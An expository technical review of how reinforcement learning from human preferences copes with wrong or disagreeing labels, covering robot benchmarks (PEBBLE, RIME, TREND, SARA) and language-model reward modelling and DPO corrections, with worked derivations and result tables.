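Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE, which three of the same researchers had developed, starts by rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show more than random twitching. It also reuses old experience, recalculating the rewards whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both methods performed fairly well with ties and skips, but often badly with noisy choices or flips.

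*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for PEBBLE with all of these annotators except the noisy one. The walking tasks are measured by a score of up to about 1,000, and the arm tasks by success rate. The label counts are for the flip test, and the other tests appear to have used the same numbers.

| Task and number of labels | Perfect | Ties | Skips | Short-sighted | 10% flips |
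|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% |

Flipped labels reduced PEBBLE's score by 15% on Walker and 53% on Quadruped. Short-sightedness lowered the score by 13% on Walker but had no effect on Quadruped, probably because a walking robot does much the same thing throughout a clip. Results on Hammer, a task in which a robot arm hammers a screw into a wall, varied too much between runs to support much of a conclusion.

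On Quadruped, annotators who called ties or skipped questions were more useful than the perfect annotator, and Lee and colleagues found the same. A likely reason is that the perfect annotator has to choose one clip even when their total rewards differ only slightly, which trains the model to separate clips that are practically equal. A tie gives the more useful information that the difference is small.

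Lee and colleagues also tried to protect PEBBLE from flipped labels by replacing each label *y* with 0.9*y* + 0.05, but this helped very little. They cite Christiano and Ibarz for this formula, but Ibarz's group applied it to the model's prediction rather than the label. Applying it to labels is label smoothing, which adds to the distortion from flips. With 10% of labels flipped, it lowers the learned difference on an obvious pair from about 2.2 to 1.8. The experiment therefore doesn't test the 2017 assumption that annotators sometimes answer at random.

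### A hundred annotators with different faults

Real projects employ many annotators, who don't all make mistakes in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 annotators with random B-Pref settings. Each had a flip rate between 0 and 20%, a discount between 0.8 and 1, and a β of 1, 5 or infinity. PEBBLE scored about 500 on Walker with these annotators, compared with about 1,000 with a perfect one.

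Their remedy restricts what the reward model can express. One network turns each observation and action into a probability distribution over a set of hidden variables, and a second calculates the reward from these. A penalty pulls the distribution towards a fixed Gaussian, which limits how much one label can move the reward. Such penalties are normally small, but here a very strong one worked best. Raising its weight from 1 to 10 to 100 increased the score on Cheetah, a running robot, from about 200 to 400 to nearly 600. Xue and colleagues also averaged several reward models, giving more weight to those whose distributions lay further from the Gaussian. On Walker, the method almost matched the score achieved with perfect labels.

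The annotators in this test all answered from the same true reward and differed only in how they erred. Xue's group also used many labels, about 100 times as many as Cheng and colleagues, who made that estimate.

### Keeping, dropping or reversing a label

The penalty in Xue's method applies to all labels alike. Christiano et al. (2017) assume a fixed rate of random answers, which reduces the effect of surprising labels, but someone has to choose the rate in advance. RIME, by Cheng and colleagues, instead compares each label with the reward model's prediction to determine whether to use it.

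The decision rests on the loss. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \;\approx\; -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.1, wrong labels cost at least 2.35 and are easy to tell apart from correct ones. At ρ = 0.69, where the model may give a correct answer only even odds, the two limits meet and the guarantee is of no further use. Nobody knows in practice which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous round. It then adds a margin for uncertainty:

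$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + b\,s$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the losses, and *b* falls from 3 to 1 during training. RIME keeps a label if its loss is below τ, trains on the opposite answer if the loss exceeds 6.91, and otherwise drops the label. A loss above 6.91 means that the model gave the annotator's answer a probability below one in a thousand.

An annotator might mistakenly prefer clip B, in which Walker stumbles, to clip A, in which it strides. If the model puts A ahead by 2 early in training, the label has a loss of 2.13. With ρ and *s* both at 0.5, the threshold is 0.69 + 0.25 + 1.5 = 2.44, so RIME keeps the wrong label. In the Walker experiments, the threshold eventually settled at 0.97, at which point RIME would drop the label even if the model's prediction had not changed. If further training puts A ahead by 8, the loss rises to 8 and RIME reverses the label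 to favor A. The reversed label has almost no effect on the model, which already favors A, but it would counteract any later drift toward B.

This sorting works only if the reward model's predictions are more accurate than the annotator's labels, and at the start they aren't. A model with random weights may drop correct labels, train on wrong ones and then sort the next batch even worse. Cheng and colleagues therefore warm-start the reward model while PEBBLE explores, by training it to predict the exploration reward, which is higher for unfamiliar states. This also keeps the reward from changing suddenly when the labels arrive, which would otherwise make the policy lose much of what it learned while exploring. But an unfamiliar state is not necessarily a good one, so a new reward model may treat a label as wrong when the annotator prefers a robot standing still to one tumbling in a novel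 way.

### When the label is right and the model is wrong

If the annotator in the Walker example had been right and the model wrong, RIME would have made the same decisions. It would have dropped the label that could correct the model, and later trained on its opposite. On Walker, the final threshold of 0.97 excluded any label to which the model gave a probability below 0.38. On Button Press, the final threshold of 0.71 raised that cutoff to 0.49, so RIME kept almost no labels that disagreed with the model.

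Several parts of the method reduce this danger. The margin is wide at the beginning, when the model is least reliable, and it widens again if the losses become more spread out, as they may when the robot starts behaving in a new way. RIME also stores the original labels and sorts them again in later rounds, so a dropped label can return. Cheng and colleagues tested the moving threshold against five fixed ones, with 30% of labels flipped:

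| Threshold | Lowest probability for a label to be kept | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, warm start only | – | 483 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 98 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 179 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 256 | 58% |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 468 | 49% |
| 1.3 | 0.27 | 325 | 57% |
| Moving | varies | 741 | 80% |

On Walker, none of the fixed thresholds did better than no filter, and the strictest did far worse. This is good evidence that rejecting contradictory labels from the start does harm, and that starting leniently prevents much of it. On Button Press, which had 20 times as many labels, even a badly chosen threshold helped.

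Without the warm start, the filter scored 688 on Walker with 10% flips, compared with 749 for plain PEBBLE and 909 for the full method. The first two scores are too close to separate with five runs each, but the filter clearly needed the warm start to help there. On Button Press with 30% flips, the filter raised the success rate from 22% to 65% without a warm start, and to 80% with one.

The evidence for reversing labels is weaker. Cheng and colleagues write that it always helped, but in one of the eight comparisons possible from their results, the success rate fell from 93% to 90%. The largest gain, from 51% to 80% on Button Press, came with standard deviations of about 30 points. They also don't report how many correct labels the filter dropped or reversed, which would test the objection most directly.

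### Results at each flip rate

With the same number of labels at every flip rate, RIME and PEBBLE achieved the following results:

| Task and number of labels | Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
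| | RIME | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME's advantage is largest at a flip rate of 20% and disappears on Quadruped and Hammer at 30%, partly because each answer carries less information. An answer carries at most 0.12 bits at a flip rate of 30%, compared with 0.53 bits at 10%. In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues compensated by collecting more labels at the higher flip rates. With 80,000 labels, RIME reached 59% on Hammer at a flip rate of 30%. A person would need 67 to 111 hours to provide that many labels at the 2017 contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

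The main experiments also tested SURF, RUNE and MRN, three methods that build on PEBBLE to get more out of each label. Averaged over five flip rates up to 30%, all three did worse than PEBBLE on every task, presumably because a wrong label does more harm to a method that relies more heavily on each one. MRN beat PEBBLE on Walker with perfect labels (914 against 877) but fell behind with flipped ones (537 against 692). RIME averaged 838 on Walker and had the highest average on every task except Cheetah, where it tied with PEBBLE.

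Adaptive denoising training, a simpler filter, came closer to RIME. It drops the labels with the largest losses, increasing the share dropped to a maximum of 30%. With 30% of labels flipped, it matched RIME on Quadruped and reached 74% on Button Press, against RIME's 80%. But the 30% maximum equaled the true flip rate, which would be unknown in a real project.

RIME also performs poorly when nearly half the labels are wrong, even with many more labels. With 45% of labels flipped, its score on Walker rose only from 164 to 313 when Cheng and colleagues increased the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000.

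### Three models that select labels for one another

A model that picks its own training labels tends to reinforce its own errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward models that select labels for one another. Each passes the 60% of labels on which it has the smallest loss to the next model, and the third passes its selection to the first. The models start from different random weights and see the labels in a different order, so an error that only one of them makes is less likely to feed back into that model's training. On the Hammer task with 40% of the labels flipped, this worked better than letting each model select its own labels.

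Huang and colleagues also found that, with 40% of the labels flipped on Hammer, about 80% of the selected labels were correct, compared with 60% of all labels. Since the models keep 60% of the labels, they must discard about 20% of the correct labels, including some useful corrections, and about 70% of the wrong ones.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations, which the policy imitates before and during reinforcement learning. These account for much of its success. On Button Press with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely, while TREND succeeded about 40% of the time with its three reward models alone and about 90% with a single demonstration added. Even when given the same demonstrations, PEBBLE and RIME did worse than TREND on all three tasks at every flip rate from 20% to 40%.

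In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret images, compared the clips in place of a person. It was wrong on 36% of the pairs in a drawer-opening task. Training directly on its labels gave a success rate of about 20%, or 40% with a demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. The mistakes came from misreading images, which makes this a more realistic test than randomly flipped labels, though it covers only one task. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the model's labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly. When half the labels are wrong, they are no better than random, and no selection method can make them useful. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

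### Learning from the winners as a group

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduces SARA, a method meant to limit the effect of wrong labels without identifying them. SARA breaks up the pairs and puts all the winning clips in one set and all the losing clips in another, with ties in both. A network learns a summary of each set that distinguishes it from the other. The reward for a piece of behaviour is its similarity to the summary of the winners. One wrong label adds a bad clip to a set of perhaps several hundred, and the summary mostly reflects what the other clips have in common.

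Breaking up the pairs loses information, because a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as a winner. This matters less if the pairs are random, since better clips then win more often. If each pair contained two clips of similar quality, good and bad clips would win about equally often.

Rajaram and colleagues used between 100 and 500 human-labelled pairs per task and flipped 0, 10, 20 or 40% of the labels, so even the 0% condition contains people's own mistakes. On one dataset from a hopping robot, 20% flips lowered SARA's score only from 85 to 83, while a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula fell from 74 to 50. But that model scored 86 with 10% flips, and its improvement over 0% can only be chance. Over 24 combinations of task and flip rate, SARA scored 5.5 points higher on average and did better in 16. The difference is statistically significant in their test, although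 the test treats the four flip rates on each task as independent evidence.

The scores also measure the learned reward imperfectly, because the policies trained on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, some of it expert. On one kitchen task, policies trained with SARA's learned reward scored 65, while those trained with the true reward scored only 45. Rajaram and colleagues do not claim that SARA should replace the Bradley-Terry model when labels are good.

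### What random flips leave out

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. Each student gave 100 labels to teach Hopper a backflip, without knowing whether a pair came from RIME or PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. RIME had failed on Cheetah with 40% of labels flipped at random, even with ten times as many labels. The tasks differ, but the students' answers were probably better than the 40% suggests. Some disagreements may have been on close pairs, where a wrong answer does little harm, and others may have reflected a reasonable view of how a backflip should look.

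Random flips are easier to filter than consistent mistakes because a reward model cannot learn to predict them from the clips. Once it has learned what the other labels have in common, the flipped labels have large losses. If people consistently misjudge one kind of behaviour, the labels with large losses are the correct ones from the few annotators who noticed. When a robot gripper appeared to hold an object because of the camera angle, RIME would have kept the labels of the evaluators who were fooled and dropped or even reversed the labels of anyone who noticed. TREND's three models would probably have agreed, and SARA would have counted the faked grasps among the typical winners.

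The B-Pref tasks also make labeling errors easier to handle because they give a reward at almost every step, so thousands of clips contain evidence about the same few movements. Lee and colleagues chose such tasks so that the difficulty of exploring wouldn't affect the comparison. None of these experiments includes a task with rare rewards, like Montezuma's Revenge, where a filter would have little basis for deciding which of the few informative labels are wrong.

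## Disagreement and wrong labels in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. It writes a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and annotators compare responses instead of clips. In the Atari and robot experiments, an answer counted as wrong if it contradicted a known reward. No such reward exists for a summary or a piece of advice, so researchers can count how often annotators disagree but can't directly measure how often they are wrong.

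### Reward models for text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The style tasks needed about 5,000 human choices each, and the summaries 60,000. Annotators picked the best of four texts for each prompt, because reading the prompt takes time and four options make better use of that time.

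The reward model gives each text a number, and the loss when the annotator picks text *b* is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

(The paper prints the formula without the minus sign.) With two options, this is the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The paper drops the assumption that 10% of answers are random, without giving a reason. If the reward model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the annotator's choice, the loss is 9.2. Assuming that 10% of answers are spread evenly at random over the four options would have limited the loss to 3.7.

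Two later OpenAI papers also left the term out. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) went back to choices between two summaries and used the plain Bradley-Terry loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used the same loss for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. The annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. This makes mistakes less independent than the 2017 model assumes, because an annotator who puts the worst of nine responses at the top gets eight pairs wrong at once. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) still presents the plain loss as the standard way to train a reward model.

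Omitting the error term may do less harm with text than it would have in Atari. Ziegler's group trained the reward model in a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, and a network that sees each label once is less likely to memorise a wrong one. Many of their comparisons were also between similar texts from the same model, where the term changes little. But a single pass does not remove the bias on clear pairs, where wrong labels make large differences look smaller than they are.

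### What annotator agreement measures

Ziegler and colleagues had five annotators answer 5% of the questions, and two of the authors later answered 100 of these for each of two tasks. Agreement here is the probability that two people pick the same text as the best of four, which would be 25% if both chose at random.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
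| An author and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

(The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and annotators, but the appendix, from which these figures come, assigns them to pairs of annotators.)

These figures don't measure error rates. If two people always chose the same text unless one of them was answering at random, agreement of 38% would mean that annotators answered 58% of the questions at random, and the authors' agreement of 62% would mean that they answered 30% at random. The authors can't have answered that many at random, because they had designed the task and were trying to label it carefully.

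Hesitation alone can produce such figures. If the four texts have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the formula above gives them probabilities of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Two annotators who choose independently with these probabilities pick the same text only 37% of the time. Without this kind of disagreement, the reward model could not learn how much the rewards differ.

Ziegler and colleagues add that the texts usually have different faults. For example, one summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything but repeats itself. Annotators have to decide which fault is worse, and honest annotators, including Ziegler and colleagues, found it hard to do this consistently.

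Some disagreement does come from poor work, and comparing the 2019 and 2020 papers suggests how much. Both used the same collection of Reddit posts, but Stiennon and colleagues supervised their annotators much more closely in 2020. They report that annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These raw figures are not comparable with those from 2019, because chance agreement was 25% in 2019 and 50% in 2020. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, agreement between researchers and annotators rose from 17% to 54%, while agreement among researchers hardly changed, at 48% and 46%. Better supervision seems to have removed most of the avoidable disagreement. Agreement was similar for InstructGPT, at about 73% among the annotators who supplied the training data.

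### When annotators differ for reasons nobody recorded

Averaging over many annotators works if their answers vary around a shared view. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns when annotators don't share a view. Their answers may depend on hidden context, the paper's term for factors missing from the data, such as an annotator's circumstances or the instructions they received.

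Suppose annotators rank three responses to a question about a medicine. Response A gives a dose that suits most people but is dangerous for those with kidney disease, B gives a cautious general answer, and C refuses to help. Healthy annotators, who make up 80% of the group, rank the responses A, B, C. The other 20% have kidney disease and rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes a mistake, but the dataset doesn't record which annotators have kidney disease.

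If every pair of responses is compared equally often, win rates alone show how the best-fitting reward model ranks the responses. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. Suppose response A is worth 1 to a healthy person and −20 to a person with kidney disease, B is worth 0.5 to everyone, and C is worth 0. If 20% of people have kidney disease and everyone picks the response worth more to them, A wins 80% of its comparisons, B wins 60% and C wins 10%. The reward model therefore ranks A first, although A is the most harmful response on average, with a mean value of −3.2.

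Ranking by share of wins is known as the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting method, and it shares that method's weaknesses. If 45% of the annotators had kidney disease, A would still beat B by 55 to 45. But B would win 72.5% of all its comparisons and A only 55%, because B always beats C. The reward model would then rank B above A. Removing C from the dataset would reverse that ranking, even if every annotator's opinion of A and B stayed the same.

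Collecting more labels does not help here, because it only measures the same mixture more precisely. Correcting for mistakes does not help either. In the first example, a researcher who treated the minority's answers as mistakes made at a flip rate of 20% would conclude that A is always better than B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people may disagree about the response for a hidden reason, and the system can then prefer responses whose scores are acceptable even at the low end. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged how helpful responses were in one part of the dataset and how harmful they were in the other. Penalising uncertain scores made the reward model less likely to favour responses that comply with jailbreaks,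 which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

### A tool that flags 39% of a dataset

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the open-source program Cleanlab to search five public datasets for labels that might be wrong. Roughly, Cleanlab trains a classifier, predicts each label with a version of the classifier that was not trained on that label, and flags the label if the prediction confidently contradicts it.

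| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The last column, which Pan and colleagues call an estimated noise ratio, measures how often a classifier's output differs from the label. Nobody checked the 125,334 flagged items in HH-RLHF by hand. A flag can mean that the annotator was wrong, the classifier was wrong, or the question has no single answer.

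HH-RLHF is a particularly doubtful case. Its training set contains 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of items in the table, so Cleanlab was apparently run on single responses. But HH-RLHF records only which of two responses an annotator preferred, and the paper doesn't explain how it derived a label for each response. If preferred responses were labeled good and rejected ones bad, a poor response that beat a worse one would be labeled good. Cleanlab might rightly flag that label even though the comparison was correct. Labels may also conflict between the two halves of the dataset, because annotators judging harm may prefer a refusal that annotators judging helpfulness would reject. SHP, which derives its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, also contains only comparisons. The three datasets with low figures have scores for individual responses, which suit the tool much better.

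The 39% figure is also hard to read as a rate of random flips. If 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of held-out labels, but reward models commonly match about 70%. This does not rule out consistent mistakes, which a reward model can learn to predict.

The distinction matters in practice because Pan's group use the noise estimate to decide how much data to ignore. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning and leaves out the labels that fit worst. The share it leaves out equals the estimated noise, so it would leave out 39% of HH-RLHF. For their experiments, the group flipped 20% of the labels in the three datasets with low noise estimates. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error by 24% on HelpSteer and by 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

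Pan and colleagues argue that real labeling mistakes depend on the text, since hard prompts cause more of them, and that older methods wrongly assume a uniform rate. But in their own tests, as they describe them, the chance of a flipped label depends only on whether the original label was good or bad. The tests therefore show that SelectiveRM copes with flips that don't depend on the text, but not how well it handles the text-dependent mistakes that motivated it.

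### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Many of the newer experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO does not train a separate reward model.

The idea starts from the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used to keep the trained model close to the original one. They subtracted from the reward a term that grows as the two models' probabilities diverge, with a constant β for its strength. Without it, the model produced strings of cheerful nonsense. Given such a penalty, the best possible policy π is known exactly. It multiplies the original model's probability ρ of each response *y* to a prompt *x* by a factor that depends on the reward:

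$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \rho(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives β ln(π/ρ) plus a number that depends only on the prompt. That number is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. The difference in reward between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ is therefore

$$s=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

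DPO puts *s* into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself to lower the loss, −ln σ(*s*), where σ is the logistic function. If training makes the preferred response 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one 20 times less likely, then with β at 0.1, a common setting, *s* is 0.6. For *s* to reach 5, the combined change must be a factor of $e^{50}$, which is a factor of about 1.28 per token if each response has 100 tokens.

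A wrong label pulls *s* towards the worse response, as it would in a reward model. Most pairs in these datasets have only one label, so only labels on similar pairs can correct a mistake.

### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Two corrections for DPO assume that a known share ε of the labels, chosen at random, names the worse response. Both combine the loss for the label as given with the loss for the opposite label, but one adds the second loss and the other subtracts it.

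Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed label smoothing for this purpose in 2023. It replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε, so the loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(s)-\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-s)$$

Differentiating it gives a pull towards the labelled response of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-s)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(s)=\sigma(-s)-\varepsilon$$

since σ(*s*) and σ(−*s*) add up to 1. The plain pull is σ(−*s*), so smoothing simply subtracts ε from it, whatever the model thinks of the label.

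Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look instead for a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Write ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) for the plain losses if the label names response A or B, and put a hat on the corrected ones. If A is the correct label, the dataset contains A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. The corrected losses must therefore satisfy two equations, one for each possible correct label:

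$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(A)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(B)=\ell(A)$$
$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(B)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(A)=\ell(B)$$

Multiply the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, and subtract. The terms with $\hat\ell(B)$ cancel, and because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is

$$\hat\ell(A)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A)-\varepsilon\,\ell(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The pull of this unbiased loss is

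$$\sigma(-s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

so it adds a constant to every label's pull where smoothing subtracts one. The two are easy to confuse. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, describe the loss by Chowdhury and colleagues as label smoothing.

This example uses a flip rate of 5% and a pair on which the model scores the better response 5 higher than the other. The last column is positive when the labels together increase this lead and negative when they decrease it.

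| Loss | Pull of a label that agrees with the model | Pull of a label that contradicts it | Net effect of 95 correct and 5 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.007 | 0.99 | −4.3 |
| Label smoothing | −0.04 | 0.94 | −8.8 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 1.05 | +0.7 |

Neither correction much changes the suspicious label's effect on training. Smoothing leaves the size of its gradient at 0.94 and the unbiased loss raises it to 1.05, while the random-answer term from Christiano et al. (2017) would cut it to 0.11.

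The unbiased loss gives each of the other 95 labels a small extra pull, and together these outweigh the five wrong labels. The net effect is 0.7, the same as that of 100 correct labels under the plain loss. With unlimited labels and the right ε, the unbiased loss and the loss with the random-answer term both recover the true difference, whatever its size, but they treat an individual surprising label in opposite ways.

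Smoothing has a different purpose. It reduces the lead whenever the lead exceeds 2.94, which is useful if each pair has only one label, because the plain loss then puts no limit on the lead. But the flips already shrink large differences, and smoothing shrinks them further.

One drawback of the unbiased loss is that the pull of a label that agrees with the model never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so on a pair with a single label the lead keeps growing at a steady rate, and the loss falls without limit. At a flip rate of 30%, this minimum is 0.75, and a label the model already fits well pulls almost half as hard as one it fits very badly. Another drawback is that the trained model depends more on which labels happen to be wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, an upper bound on the shortfall in performance that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional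 to the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same bound therefore requires 23% more labels at a flip rate of 5% than with no flipped labels, and about six times as many at 30%.

Both corrections need a value for ε. If the true error rate is 5% and the researcher assumes 10%, the unbiased loss has no finite best fit for any pair on which more than 90% of the labels would agree. Setting ε to the 39% that Cleanlab flagged in HH-RLHF would be far worse, because the gradient from every label, taken with respect to the reward difference, would then have a magnitude of at least 1.8.

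### Random flips in practice

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared these corrections on PKU-SafeRLHF, using its labels for which of two responses was safer. They flipped up to 30% of the training labels at random and trained Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters. A language model then judged the trained model's responses to the test prompts, and the table gives the percentage it classified as unsafe. Before training, the figure was 73%.

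| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| Unbiased loss | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Dr. DPO, an earlier method, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. CompassDPO goes further, in two steps. First, once 30% of training is over, it picks the few pairs in each batch whose labels conflict most strongly with the model's predictions and mixes in the loss for the opposite label. By the formula above, this is label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. For most pairs ε is zero, but for those with the strongest conflict it can reach 1, which reverses the label. Second, it reduces the influence of pairs with the highest 30% of losses in the batch. The second step accounted for more of the improvement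 than the first. Similarly, reversing labels contributed little reliable benefit in the robot experiments.

The unbiased loss worked as intended. Going from no flips to 30% raised its share of unsafe responses by 7.9 points, the smallest increase in the table, compared with 11.9 for plain DPO and 14.9 for Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO have most of their advantage even without added flips, so that part can't come from resistance to them. Comparing increases is a little unfair to these two, since plain DPO started close to the untrained model and had less safety improvement to lose. Liu and colleagues also don't report how much results varied between runs, and their two judges disagreed, with the first classifying 57% of plain DPO's responses as unsafe and the second only 19%.

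The effect of the corrections on labels that nobody had flipped was clearer in larger models. On Llama-3-8B, 27% of responses were unsafe after plain DPO, 38% after label smoothing and 7% after the unbiased loss. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 21%, 32% and 5%. If Cleanlab's estimate of 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF is roughly right, there was little noise to correct, and the differences more likely come from the constant in the pull. The unbiased loss keeps pushing the model towards the safer response long after it has learned the preference, while label smoothing stops pushing early. A low score on this measure doesn't prove that the model learned the preferences more accurately, because a model that refused every request would score zero.

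### Mistakes that depend on the text

Real annotators' mistakes are more likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of text than to be random. For example, an annotator may prefer a response because it is long and looks thorough.

Suppose annotators always recognise the better response when it is the longer of the two, but choose wrongly 60% of the time when it is the shorter. If both kinds of pair are equally common, 30% of all labels are wrong. Even if a researcher knows this rate and sets ε to 0.3, correcting for it can make the result worse. On pairs where the better response is shorter, the plain loss learns a difference of 0.41 in favour of the wrong response, and the unbiased loss increases this to 1.10. Smoothing reduces it to 0.16, but also limits the difference on the perfectly labelled pairs to 0.85. No value of ε below one half can reverse the learned preference on pairs where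 the better response is shorter, because most of their labels are wrong.

Cho, Kim and Kim tested something similar with Pythia on HH-RLHF. In one experiment they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped labels to make shorter responses appear better. They measured how often the trained models ranked held-out pairs correctly. Dr. DPO resisted random flips, but it did worse than plain DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%. A plausible reason is that the model soon learned to prefer short responses, and Dr. DPO then gave less weight to the correct labels that contradicted this preference.

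Their own method, GAPO, did best with both kinds of flip. For each batch, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average lead of the preferred responses, and it gives less weight to pairs whose lead shrinks a lot under this shift. The weights don't depend directly on whether the model currently agrees with the label, which may be why length-dependent flips did less damage.

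GAPO does not separate right labels from wrong ones very well. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the average weight of flipped pairs was only 17% lower than that of the others after the first pass through the data. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, only 30% were flipped. Cho and colleagues say that the method doesn't detect noise.

They also trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. They measured how often a judge preferred its responses to those of a reference model, adjusted for length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the original model for comparison.

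| Method | Original labels | 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 | 25.1 |
| Dr. DPO | – | 27.4 |
| GAPO | 35.7 | 27.8 |

GAPO lost 7.9 points and SimPO lost 7.0, so GAPO's lead under noise comes from its higher score before noise was added. GAPO's lead over Dr. DPO is smaller than the variation Cho and colleagues found between training runs with the original labels.

Duan and colleagues observe that reward models often overvalue length or style, partly because annotators are inconsistent and partly because neural networks tend to learn whatever simple feature predicts the labels. They build the reward from a small number of hidden factors and push the rest towards zero, which makes the network less likely to rely on accidental patterns. But if annotators favour long responses, length predicts their choices well, so a method that keeps the most predictive factors may not remove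 it.

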